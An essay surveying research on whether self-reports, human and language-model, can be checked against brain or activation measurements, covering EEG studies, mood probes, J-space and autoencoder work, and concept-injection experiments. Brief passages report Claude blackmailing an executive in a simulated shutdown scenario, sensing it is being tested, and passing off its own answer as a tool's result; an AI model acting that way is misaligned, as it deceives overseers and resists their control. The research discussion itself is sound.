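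A harder problem is that the researchers used the reports to interpret the brain measure. They found the frontal pattern by sorting the EEG by what people said, and took it to reflect preparation largely because people had said they were prepared. If a later participant shows the pattern but says he was daydreaming, it is hard to tell whether his report or that interpretation is wrong. The interpretation does have some independent support, because the pattern went with faster responses and earlier studies had linked synchrony to attention. A better test would define each person's pattern from the first few sessions and then use EEG alone to predict what he will say in later ones. Even if the predictions succeeded, they would show only that the pattern and the reports go together. Researchers would have grounds to overrule a report only if the EEG had been better than reports at predicting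 something else, such as how quickly or accurately the person responds.

### Which way the constraint ran

In the 2002 experiment, the reports changed how the researchers analysed the EEG, but in Lutz and Thompson's account nobody revised a report because of the EEG. They write only that brain data "might eventually" constrain first-person data. The experiment therefore went beyond correlation in one direction and completed only the first two of Lutz and Thompson's three parts.

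Research on epilepsy came closest to using brain data and first-person reports to guide each other. Froese and Sykes, in *The pragmatics, embodiment, and efficacy of lived experience*, describe it as a pioneering example. Varela and his colleagues in Paris knew that brain activity near the source of a seizure becomes less synchronised beforehand, and researchers had assumed that this starts about five minutes before the seizure. The group interviewed patients to find out whether they felt anything in that period. Unexpectedly, the patients described changes that had begun hours earlier. When the researchers went back to recordings from inside the skull, they found that the loss of synchrony also began about five hours before the seizure.

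Here a brain finding prompted the interviews, and the interviews led the researchers to a part of the recording they would otherwise have had no reason to examine. That is better evidence than a correlation between two things measured together, because the reports could easily have led nowhere. However, the patients were looking back from a seizure they knew had happened. Anyone asked what came before a bad event is likely to remember a headache or a strange mood, even one that also occurs on uneventful days. Reports made before patients knew whether a seizure was coming would be more convincing. The reports led to a revised estimate of when the brain changes begin, but the recordings did not correct what any patient had said.

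Froese and Sykes also discuss a case in which data counted against a phenomenological idea. Nelson and colleagues (2020) studied people with a first episode of psychosis, people at high risk of one and healthy volunteers. The researchers expected disturbances in the sense of self to be associated with aberrant salience, the tendency to find ordinary things unusually significant. They found no relationship between the two, and suggested that aberrant salience may be more closely related to a disturbed experience of the world. This result corrected a theory about a group of patients, not any individual's account of herself.

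In a third case, five people recalled their near-death experiences under hypnosis while researchers recorded EEG. The recordings differed between these memories and other happy memories. Froese and Sykes conclude that neuroscience has accepted careful first-person methods as a useful tool, but that the programme has mostly used them to find correlations. Varela had wanted more than that, including an account of how experience itself affects the brain.

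### Bayne's objections and a different idea of truth

In *Closing the gap?* (2004), the philosopher Tim Bayne complained that neurophenomenologists' aims were obscure, and asked how far they had a distinctive and unified programme. Lutz's *Introduction* (2004) to the same journal issue sets out two of Bayne's arguments. The first is that neurophenomenology is inconsistent, because it treats experience as irreducible to the brain but also promises to reveal the causal principles behind conscious activity. The second is that Husserl's phenomenology has no special way of describing experience and does not differ from introspection.

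Evan Thompson replies to the first objection in the same issue, saying that Varela never meant to solve the hard problem on its own terms because he rejected the sharp opposition between mental and physical that creates it. The evidence about reports doesn't depend on whether this removes the inconsistency, because a researcher can sort trials by what people say without taking a view on whether experience reduces to brain activity.

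The second argument matters more in practice, because if bracketing is just introspection under another name, all of Schwitzgebel's doubts apply to it. Lutz replies that some phenomenological methods involve simply noticing an experience without judging it, while introspection involves a more active attention to its objects. He thinks the important thing for experiments is to get beyond the attitude that one can "just take a look". His reply describes a difference in what people try to do, but whether trying produces better reports would need to be tested. For instance, researchers could give one group the training and another group the same amount of practice without it, then compare how well each group's reports predict EEG or performance.

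Claire Petitmengin and Michel Bitbol defend first-person reports more radically. Their article *The validity of first-person descriptions as authenticity and coherence* argues that the critics know too little about how introspection works and have a naive idea of scientific objectivity. A description is usually considered true if it matches an earlier experience, but they redefine its truth in terms of how authentically the person arrived at it and how coherent it is. This definition is attractive because nobody can directly compare a description with the original experience. Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013), in *A defense of introspection from within*, add that people use reproducible criteria of this kind to probe whether their own reports are authentic and complete. They conclude that introspection probably has enough resources to "take care of itself".

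In *On the possibility and reality of introspection*, Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013) concede that a person's report may be flawed if we treat it as an exhaustive description and objective knowledge of the processes in her mind. They suggest that Nisbett and Wilson's followers and the defenders of introspection may not really disagree, because the two sides mean different things by "knowledge".

This may be a fair settlement between philosophers, but it doesn't establish whether a report is accurate, since a confabulation can be perfectly coherent. Signs that a person is reliving an episode, such as slower speech and concrete detail, are useful evidence if reports that show them are accurate more often. Finding that out requires comparing some reports with something outside them. Petitmengin's own choice-blindness experiment made such a comparison by testing interviews against swapped photographs.

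Butler raises a different objection in *Introspective Knowledge of Experience and Its Role in Consciousness Studies*. He thinks Petitmengin and Bitbol still picture introspection as a relation between a knower and a separate experience that she gets closer to, and he considers this metaphor misleading. But even if there is no gap between having an experience and knowing it, a person still has to put the experience into words, and she can make mistakes in doing so.

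### Computational versions

Much recent work in the programme studies experienced meditators, who can hold a state steady and describe it in detail. In the chapter *An Overview of Neurophenomenological Approaches to Meditation*, which draws on work up to 2025, Lutz, Abdoun and colleagues divide the field into five approaches. These range from long interviews meant to find new features of experience, through rating scales and experiments that add brain or behavioural measures, to two kinds of mathematical modelling. Across this range, researchers replace "thick" descriptions, which are rich and slow to collect, with "thin" ones that are simple enough to analyse statistically.

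The most ambitious approach, deep computational neurophenomenology, uses generative models, which simulate data from hidden quantities and let researchers infer the likely values of those quantities from real data. The usual framework is active inference, a theory in which an agent holds beliefs about what causes its sensations and acts partly to reduce its uncertainty. A model is "deep" if it also includes estimates about its own modelling, such as how reliable its sensory input is. Researchers aim to account for both a trained person's reports and her brain activity with one model. Lutz and colleagues present this as a framework that could help explain consciousness. Ordinary computational phenomenology, the other modelling approach, can be done without brain data, but then researchers have nothing they can use to correct a report.

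A simpler calculation shows how a model of this sort could correct a self-report. Suppose a participant in the illusion experiment is ready on 80% of trials. He says "ready" on 90% of the trials when he is ready, but also on 30% of those when he isn't. If he says "ready", the odds that he was are (0.8/0.2) × (0.9/0.3) = 12 to 1, a probability of 92%. Now suppose his usual EEG pattern is missing, which happens on 30% of ready trials and 80% of unready ones. The odds fall to 12 × (0.3/0.8) = 4.5 to 1, or 82%. If he was also slow to press the button, which happens on 20% of ready trials and 70% of unready ones, the odds fall to about 1.3 to 1, or 56%.

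The calculation depends on knowing those percentages. If researchers estimate them by sorting trials according to the reports, they have assumed that the reports are right. When a state is either present or absent, they can in principle avoid this assumption by using three informative measures, such as reports, EEG and reaction times. If the measures' errors are independent, three are enough to estimate how reliable each one is without treating any of them as the truth. But the doubt about reaction times applies here too. If a participant decides that he was unready because he noticed he was slow, the errors in his report and his reaction time are not independent.

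### What a model study would need

The 2002 experiment relied on the brain responding differently each time to the same picture. A language model that processes the same text twice computes almost exactly the same activations, so researchers would have to look for variation elsewhere. They could, for example, give a model several hundred sums to answer without writing out any steps. It might estimate some answers, work out others by combining digits, and recall others from training.

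For the first half of reciprocal constraint, the model would describe in its own words how it reached each answer. The researchers would define categories from its descriptions of one set of sums, then test on a fresh set whether those categories separate the activations into distinct groups. It would have to be impossible to find these groups by sorting the sums and answers alone. A second model that saw the same sums and answers should also be worse at the sorting than the first.

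The other half needs facts about the activations that researchers established without using the reports, preferably by changing the activations and watching the answer change. Anthropic's trace of Claude adding 36 and 59 comes close. It contradicted the model's claim to have carried the 1, but the researchers had not used that claim to find anything in the trace. The illusion experiment did the reverse, using reports to analyze brain activity but not using brain activity to check the reports.

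To complete the neurophenomenological method, researchers would have to give the model the correction and see whether its descriptions of how it does new sums improved. This test is easy to get wrong, because a model that has read or trained on the correction can repeat it about every sum, just as it can say that it is a transformer. They could guard against this by using sums that the model handles in different ways, or by altering its activations so that it switches method on some of them, and then checking whether its descriptions change with the method.

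## Checking a model's reports against its activations

Researchers have begun to compare models' reports with their activations, though mostly on simpler questions than how a model did a sum. In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell (2026) asked models to rate their own moods on a numerical scale, a standard tool in psychology. He concluded that such ratings can help track a model's internal states, alongside probes.

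### Rating happiness from 0 to 9

The study mainly used Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. It held 40 ten-turn conversations on everyday subjects such as meal planning, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the user. Martorell then went back to each turn and asked the model to rate how happy it was at that moment, from 0 to 9. Other questions covered interest, focus and impulsivity. Each time, the model saw one question and the conversation up to that turn, but not its earlier ratings.

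To measure wellbeing from the model's activations, Martorell had it answer 20 to 24 neutral questions, such as how photosynthesis works, once under instructions meant to make it happy and once under instructions meant to make it sad. Subtracting the average activations in the sad condition from those in the happy one gives a direction, v, which serves as the probe. A later reply's probe score measures how far its activations extend along v, so a higher score means they more closely resemble those behind the happy answers.

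On new test texts, the average scores for the two ends of each scale were between 1.67 and 3.60 standard deviations apart, so the probes can distinguish, for example, happy text from sad text. Martorell accepts that the probes may also pick up persona or style, so this separation alone doesn't show that the score measures the model's wellbeing.

The model also kept giving the same few ratings. To address this problem, Martorell calculated an expected rating from the probability the model gave to each digit: 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 9 × P(9). If a model gives "7" a probability of 60% and "8" a probability of 40%, its most likely answer is "7", but its expected rating is 7.4. This recovers information that the written answer loses. The study's main results therefore describe these expected ratings, not the written answers a user would read.

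The expected ratings correlated with probe scores taken before the question, with correlations ranging from 0.40 for focus to 0.76 for interest. The best-fitting rising curve explained between 12% and 54% of the variance. Random directions in the activations explained 3% to 11%, so the result for focus is weak. In the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation reached 0.93 for wellbeing and 0.96 for interest but was −0.23 for focus, meaning that the model rated itself slightly less focused when the probe score was higher.

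Martorell also steered the model by adding the probe's direction to its activations while it ran. Across the full range of steering strengths, the model's ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus moved by 1.5 to 3.2 points, and those of impulsivity by about half a point. The ratings therefore depend on activations along these directions, but this doesn't show that the model based them on a state of its own. A model steered towards cheerful writing would probably give higher wellbeing ratings, just as it would use more cheerful adjectives. One check would be to ask the steered model to rate the user's happiness. If that rating rose as much, it would show that the steering had changed how the model writes about happiness in general.

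### What the question may change

Martorell took each probe score from the model's reply before the rating question, so that the question could not affect the score. Asking a model how happy it is might activate its representation of happiness, and its rating would then describe a state the question had produced.

Asking a model about its internal state could change that state. Descriptive Experience Sampling (DES) tries to reduce this effect, called reactivity, in people by using a random beep. With a model, researchers could measure the size of the effect by reading the probe before and after the question.

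Even after a large shift, the ratings could still put the earlier states in the right order if the question raised every score by the same amount. They would fail if the shift varied so much between conversations that it hid the differences between the earlier states. Martorell's correlations with the earlier scores suggest that this did not happen for wellbeing or interest in the 3B model.

Martorell also found these correlations among first turns alone, at 0.52 for wellbeing and 0.55 for interest. Ratings and states could become correlated because both drift as a conversation goes on, but no such drift could have occurred by the first turn. The first-turn correlation for focus was only 0.26, which could have been chance.

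This design suggests a general test, in which a report counts only if it tracks the model's state before the question. Researchers would save the model partway through a conversation, record the probe reading, and ask a copy the question. They would then check whether the copy's rating predicts the earlier reading, even among cases with the same reading after the question. Any steering should stop before the question begins. The model can still use its activations from earlier tokens, so if steering changes its rating, the earlier state probably had some influence. A second model that reads the same conversation should predict the earlier reading less accurately than the copy's rating does.

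Reports about goals raise the same difficulty. Asking a model whether it aims to be honest may activate its representation of honesty, and its "yes" may then be true for the next few sentences even if the model doesn't usually have that aim. To validate the answer, researchers would have to compare it with how copies of the model behave when they haven't been asked about honesty.

### Which states can reach words

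A question can also bring up information that the model was already using but was not ready to state. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found this in Anthropic's Claude models while looking for a counterpart to the "global workspace". In one theory of the brain, this workspace is a small shared channel for the information that people can report and reason with, and most processing happens outside it.

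Their method starts from the words a model might produce. For each layer, they computed a matrix

J = average of ∂(final-layer activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

over many positions in 1,000 texts. Such a matrix of rates of change is called a Jacobian. It converts a small change at one layer into the change to expect at the last layer, where the model reads off its next token. From J, the researchers obtained a pattern for every word in the model's vocabulary, namely the change in activations that makes the model likelier to produce that word now or later. Averaging over many texts removes effects that are peculiar to one of them. What remains marks a word as something the model could mention if the occasion arose.

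The researchers then approximated the activations at each moment as a mixture of a few of these patterns, usually no more than 25. They call the set of all such mixtures the J-space. Any part of the activations that the mixture doesn't capture lies outside the J-space.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary, describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The pattern for "Soccer" was strong just before the answer, and Claude answered "Soccer". When the researchers replaced it with an equally strong pattern for "Rugby", Claude named rugby. The summary contrasts this with a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. If the pattern had only tracked Claude's choice, replacing it would not have changed the answer.

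The researchers read the pattern at the last moment before Claude answered and made the swap at every position, so these results don't rule out that Claude settled on soccer only when it had to name a sport. They came closer to testing an earlier state when they planted a pattern such as "lightning" only while Claude was reading a question about implanted thoughts. Claude later reported lightning, and the planted pattern did not make it use the word anywhere else in its reply.

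To test whether the J-space matters more than other activations, the researchers recorded Claude's activation pattern for a concept and split it into the parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it brought the new item into Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the outside part at the same strength did so in 5% of trials, and in none when the researchers held the relevant J-space patterns fixed. Most of Claude's representation of a concept such as soccer apparently doesn't directly affect its answers about that concept.

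Part of this result follows from the method, since the researchers had defined the patterns by their effect on words. The patterns' effects on reasoning were less predictable. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answered 8. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, it answered 6, although neither animal appeared in the prompt or the answer. So if Claude reported that it had thought of a spider, it would be naming a state that helped produce its answer.

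Other processing did not depend on the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude was processing a Spanish passage, it said the language was French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The pattern for "Spanish" was visible in both kinds of task, so finding a word in the J-space shows that the information is present, as a successful probe does, but not that the model is using it.

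In another test, Claude continued a text while keeping its lines to the right width, and numbers for the width did not appear in its J-space. They appeared when the researchers asked how long the lines were. For one passage, Claude answered 46. When the researchers replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties in its J-space, Claude answered 65 but still broke the line in the same place.

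Suppose someone then asks Claude why it started a new line, and it replies that the old one had reached 46 characters. The reply might be accurate, because Claude does use line length when it writes. But the question would have brought the number into the J-space, so the report would depend on a state that was absent when Claude broke the line. Questions about intermediate results, such as the spider, look more promising than questions about practised skills. Even then, a model may be able to report a result without being able to report how it got that result. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, its J-space contained 21, 42 and then 49, but the presence of 21 does not explain how the network added 4 and 17.

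The boundary of the J-space is only approximate. The method finds only concepts that a single token can express, and many important concepts take several. A model might therefore be able to report a goal such as "please the user without lying" even if no single pattern represents it. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory, also raise limits to the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*. They propose further tests and note that Anthropic's study was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions. Anthropic says that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has replicated some of the findings on an openly available model.

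### Translating activations into English

Single words give only a rough idea of a model's internal state. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained models to turn activations into whole paragraphs. If these paragraphs were trustworthy, researchers could check a model's account of its reasoning against a description of the activations behind that reasoning.

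A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both adapted from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in the place where a word would enter the network and writes a description of it. The reconstructor predicts the activation from this description alone. Training rewards both parts for a small squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction. After training, the autoencoders for three Claude models recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

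This objective doesn't require readable English. To make the text readable, the researchers first trained both parts on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting from that style. This training is part of the reason the descriptions sound like plausible summaries.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to find the activation. They imagine a description with two claims, first that the state occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and second that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Those words alone might be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, replacing the second claim with one that the model is estimating the reader's social class might barely change the score. Even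 when a claim improves the score, it does so by moving the reconstruction closer to the original, whether or not the claim is true.

A model's description can be good enough to identify an internal state and still be wrong about what that state does. A high score is therefore no evidence that the description gets this right, though the argument doesn't show that the descriptions are usually false.

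As well as using the score, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether editing a description could change the model's output. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, they changed a description of its activations to mention a rhyme on "mouse" instead of "rabbit". They reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. In another test, Claude's instructions implied that even numbers would earn a reward, and it gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a steering direction that made odd answers more common.

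The second result is more persuasive because the edit did not mention odd numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take it as evidence that the description captured Claude's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit may have worked like a new instruction, and that the state could equally be a representation of the task or a leaning towards certain outputs. The edit shows that the state affects the choice, but several descriptions of the state would predict the same effect.

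In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often the descriptions contain unsupported claims. They tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released and trained three more by the same method. A language model split each description into claims and compared them with the text given to the original model. They also tested whether a model could use the description to pick the text's real continuation from ten candidates.

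| Autoencoder | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text | Continuations picked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Released, Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Released, Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Released, Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Released, Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |
| Retrained, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 97.6% |
| Retrained, Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 96.2% |
| Retrained, Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 96.0% |

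A description can be useful even if it is mostly unsupported, because a wrong detail may still reflect the right topic. For example, one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description contained three wrong names, Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell, but it was still clear from them that the text was about someone's real name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had similarly found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims recurring over several tokens were more likely to be true.

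They had also found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. But in the three systems that Lek and colleagues trained, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Lek and colleagues reduced this increase by training the reconstructor to allow for a range of activations that could fit a description, instead of guessing one.

The judge checked claims only against the text, so these rates don't measure how often the verbalizer is wrong about the model's thinking. A claim such as "The model plans to rhyme with rabbit" could count as unsupported and still be true. But the rates do show that the verbalizer readily invents details, and a developer who used its output to overrule a self-report might be replacing one confabulation with another. As with the EEG patterns, researchers would first have to establish what the output means.

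That is hardest to establish for the states developers most want to check. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions showed signs of Claude knowing it was in a test on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, compared with less than 1% for ordinary use of the Claude website. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the measure also fell when they made test scenarios more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing only how artificial a prompt looks would have produced the same results.

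The J-space study adds an intervention on a similar state. In a simulated office where Claude could blackmail an executive to avoid a shutdown, the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space, and it did not blackmail the executive. It sometimes did when those and related patterns were switched off. The state evidently affected Claude's behaviour, but here too it may have been a sense that the emails looked artificial rather than a belief that it was being tested.

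### Correction in both directions

Martorell's study makes slight use of the first half of reciprocal constraint, in which researchers use reports to interpret internal measurements. Martorell excluded two combinations of model and state when calculating how the results improved with model size, because steering moved their ratings the wrong way. The probes may have been poor, or the models may have been unable to report those states. Either way, Martorell partly used the ratings to choose which probes to count, so the remaining agreement between ratings and probes is less impressive.

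The autoencoder study has an example that resembles the second half, in which internal measurements correct a report. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a software tool rigged to return 492. The correct answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, which gave the impression that the answer came from the tool. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer in advance and used that instead of the tool's result, and a separate trace of the computation supported this. But nobody had first used Claude's own account to interpret the activations or tested whether the correction improved its later accounts.

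Training a model to describe itself differently can change the states it describes. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, using answers that expressed ethical principles, but did not train its behaviour in the tasks themselves. Afterwards it behaved dishonestly less often in uninterrupted tasks, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space. Suppressing the patterns for those words undid most of the improvement. If a model's reports match its activations better after such training, researchers would need measurements from before and after to tell whether the reports had become more accurate or the states had changed to match them.

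## Injecting a concept and asking the model about it

To check a model's report against its activations, a researcher must first work out what the activations mean. Lindsey's best-known experiment, first published in October 2025, avoids this difficulty with concept injection. The experimenter adds a pattern with a known meaning to the model's activations, then asks the model whether it notices anything.

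### Planting a word

To get a pattern for "bread", Lindsey asked a Claude model "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer just before it replied. Subtracting the average activations for the same request about other words leaves a pattern, v, that is distinctive of bread. In the test, the experimenter adds this pattern back at the same layer:

new activations = old activations + α × v

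The number α sets the strength of the injection. The experimenter first tells the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half the trials, then asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection begins just before this question and continues while the model replies. The prompt is the same with or without an injection, so it contains no clue to the right answer.

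Another language model graded the replies. A successful reply had to be coherent, claim to detect a thought, name the right concept, and make the claim before mentioning the word. Lindsey tried 50 words at many layers. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, they never claimed to detect one.

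These figures make a "yes" much more informative than a "no". Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Suppose half the trials contain an injection, and a model says yes on 20% of those trials and 3% of the others. A "yes" then raises the probability of an injection from 50% to 87%, while a "no" lowers it only to 45%.

In some failures, the injected word affected the reply without the model noticing. After an injection of "ocean", one model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Another began to deny detecting anything, said its mental state felt like its typical "amphitheaters", and then corrected itself. Strong injections overwhelmed the model. After a strong injection of "dust", for example, it claimed there was a speck of dust.

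### Lindsey's four criteria

The experiment directly tests two of Lindsey's four criteria for introspective awareness, accuracy and grounding, because the experimenter knows which concept was injected and can omit the injection. A third criterion, internality, excludes any report that the model could have inferred from its own earlier text, such as the amphitheatre reply.

The remaining criterion is metacognitive representation, which requires the model to register something about its own state before putting it into words. Lindsey imagines stimulating a model so that it tends to say "love" and then asking what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", as it would anyway, and the stimulation makes it finish with "love". The answer is true and depends on the state, but the model recognised nothing about itself before the word appeared.

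A yes-or-no question is harder to answer this way, because the injected pattern for "bread" has no obvious connection to the word "yes". Lindsey accepts that this is only indirect evidence of metacognitive representation. The rest of a successful reply may be invented. For example, the experiment doesn't test whether a thought feels "overly intense" when Claude says it does.

### Whether injection merely changes the answer to "yes"

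An injection might make a model say yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. A model might also say yes because that answer lets it talk about the injected concept. To test this, Lindsey invited the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of injections.

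*Introspection or entropy?*, an analysis of 14 open models, argues that counting answers can hide a general shift toward yes. It instead measures the log-odds of a yes, log(P(yes)/P(no)). For example, if an injection raises the log-odds by 2 on every question, a model that starts at −8 when asked whether the Earth is flat becomes more likely to say yes, but its probability only rises from 0.03% to 0.25%, which a count of answers would miss. If the model starts at −1 when asked whether it detects a thought, the same shift raises the probability from 27% to 73%.

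Across the 14 models, the shift on the detection question exceeded the shift on factual questions by an average of only 0.01 (95% interval −0.14 to 0.16). But the difference varied widely between models, from +4.14 for a small Qwen model to −2.83 for a larger one.

The proposed explanation is that injection makes models less certain (raises their entropy), which pulls confident yes and no answers towards the middle. Injection pushed several models towards no on "Is the Earth round?", which a simple bias towards yes would not do. Other models didn't fit the pattern, although it was clearer with the questions ordered by each model's initial confidence.

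On this account, naming the concept needs no introspection either. The injection is still active while the model replies, so once it has said yes, "bread" is a likely next word. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, a 2026 study of two models with a different internal design, shows how easy this step can be. When the researchers supplied the words "Yes, I detect an injected thought", the most likely next word was the right one for 49 of 101 concepts in one model and 93 of 99 in the other. The researchers note that this does not establish that either model would have detected the injection unprompted.

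### Injections that stop before the question

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) removed this help by injecting a concept only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first part of a conversation. They switched the injection off before asking about it. The model could still use its stored activations from the earlier text, but the injection was no longer pushing it towards the concept as it answered.

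The model's intermediate layers showed a signal of the injection that was almost absent from its answers. The probability of answering yes was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then read the intermediate layers as if each were the last, a technique called the logit lens. With an injection, the probability of yes came close to 100% a few layers before the end and then fell sharply.

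When the researchers added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier activations, the probability that the model answered yes rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one. The effect of wording was hard to predict, though. Asking vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" worked well without an explanation, and best after a page of meaningless filler text. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document made detection worse.

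Injection barely changed the answers to questions with obvious answers. It had more effect on questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, raising the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points. With some wordings, these answers changed more than the answers about injection did, as the entropy account predicts.

The researchers also asked the model to pick the injected concept from a numbered list of nine, which they shuffled between trials. They again read its answer from a late layer. Perfect identification would have given 3.17 bits of information, and the best wording gave 1.66 bits. The model nearly always identified "programming" but never identified "cats" or "bread".

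In a comment on *Introspection or entropy?*, a member of Pearson-Vogel's team argued that a loss of certainty could not produce these identifications. That seems right. But the model identified concepts best under a wording where its yes-or-no answers were no better than chance. The concept evidently persisted in the stored activations, and the model could use it to choose a number without recognising that anyone had injected it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limitation.

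### Finding the altered place

Experimenters can also avoid yes-or-no answers by asking where the injection was. Hahami and colleagues (2025) found that a general shift towards answering yes explained part of the apparent detection. But models still did better than chance when asked which of ten sentences had received the injection, where a shift towards yes would not favour any one sentence. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) describes a similar test in which two sentences receive the same concept at different strengths and the model has to say where it is stronger. The experimenters then swap the strengths, so a model that always chooses the first sentence does no better than chance.

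In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) altered one of ten words or none. Guessing among the ten would be right 10% of the time. Averaged over six ways of labelling the words, Gemma 3 12B chose the right one on 66% of trials, Qwen3 4B on 54% and Llama 3.1 8B on 44%. With random patterns of the same size, accuracy was below chance, so the models were not simply finding the largest disturbance.

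The researchers selected the 300 concepts that worked best, so the rates would be lower for an arbitrary concept. False alarms were also far more common than in Lindsey's Claude models. Llama pointed to a word on 37% of trials in which nothing had changed. Even so, these models can report something about their activations, and a loss of certainty does not explain this ability.

### Noticing a change and guessing its content

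Lindsey graded detecting a thought and naming it together. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) measured them separately in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injecting 821 concepts into two very large open models. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen3 235B claimed to detect an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies but named the right concept in only 13.9%. The figures for Llama 3.1 405B were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported a thought in the few dozen trials without an injection.

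The wrong guesses were mostly unrelated to the injected concepts. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers, 74.8% were "apple". Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple", and both models tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant things. If the models had partly detected the concept, injecting "violin" should have produced guesses such as "music" more often than guesses of fruit.

Detecting an injection and identifying the concept also differed in timing. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began to reply, it detected about as many injections but mentioned the right concept much less often, especially for injections in later layers. "Apple" typically appeared about 12 words into a reply, while correct names came later, after about 43 words in one condition. They conclude that the model first notices something unusual and then guesses what it is, with the continuing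 injection sometimes pushing it towards the right word. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who register an effect and make up an explanation.

*Introspection or entropy?* reports a similar result. Experimenters injected the pattern for one concept, then asked the model about either that concept or a different one, such as "oceans" after injecting "masquerades". None of the 14 models answered yes significantly more often when asked about the injected concept. The paper counts this as evidence against introspection, but a model that detected a change without identifying its content would have given the same answers.

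Which reading is right depends on whether injection changes the model's answers about its own state more than its answers to other questions. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At one of the better layers, it said on 29% of trials that it could feel itself having hands, and on 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often than this when asked about its own injected thoughts, so it still seems to detect some injections, but far fewer than the headline rates suggest.

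Lederman and Mahowald also found that injection lowered the odds of the model answering yes to simple factual questions whose correct answer was no. The entropy account predicts the opposite. The two analyses used different layers and strengths, and nobody has yet explained the disagreement.

### When the prompt makes the state unusual

Singh and colleagues ask whether a model that notices something unusual is noticing an injection in particular. They added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt "You are obsessed with X" and that everything it wanted to say related to X. This prompt should make the model's internal state unusual without an injection.

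In the original test, where the only choices were an injected thought or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected many injections with few false alarms, but they also reported injections in the obsession trials. When Singh and colleagues added a third choice, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama did little better than chance and often chose injection, while Qwen3 32B mostly said there had been no intervention. Gemma 3 27B largely passed the original test but failed the new one, and Qwen2.5 72B hardly ever reported an intervention of any kind. Singh and colleagues write in their introduction that four models frequently mistook the prompt for an injection, but the models failed in different ways.

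Singh and colleagues' result counts against the claim that these models detect interventions as such, but it does not rule out that they can monitor their own states. Singh and colleagues agree that a system could do this without knowing where the states came from. A person with a tune stuck in her head may be right about the tune without knowing whether she heard it in a shop or a neuroscientist stimulated her brain. Likewise, a model told that it is obsessed with sushi may be right that sushi is having an unusual influence on its processing and wrong about the cause.

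Their main argument does not depend on this experiment. It runs as follows:

1. Introspection in the strong sense needs second-order representation, so a state that merely varies with another state is not enough.
2. A mechanism with no such representation could give the same answers. For example, a rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large.
3. Correct answers therefore can't establish introspection unless the two kinds of mechanism would answer differently.
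4. In Lindsey's test they would answer alike, because every trial with an injection is also a trial with an unusual state.

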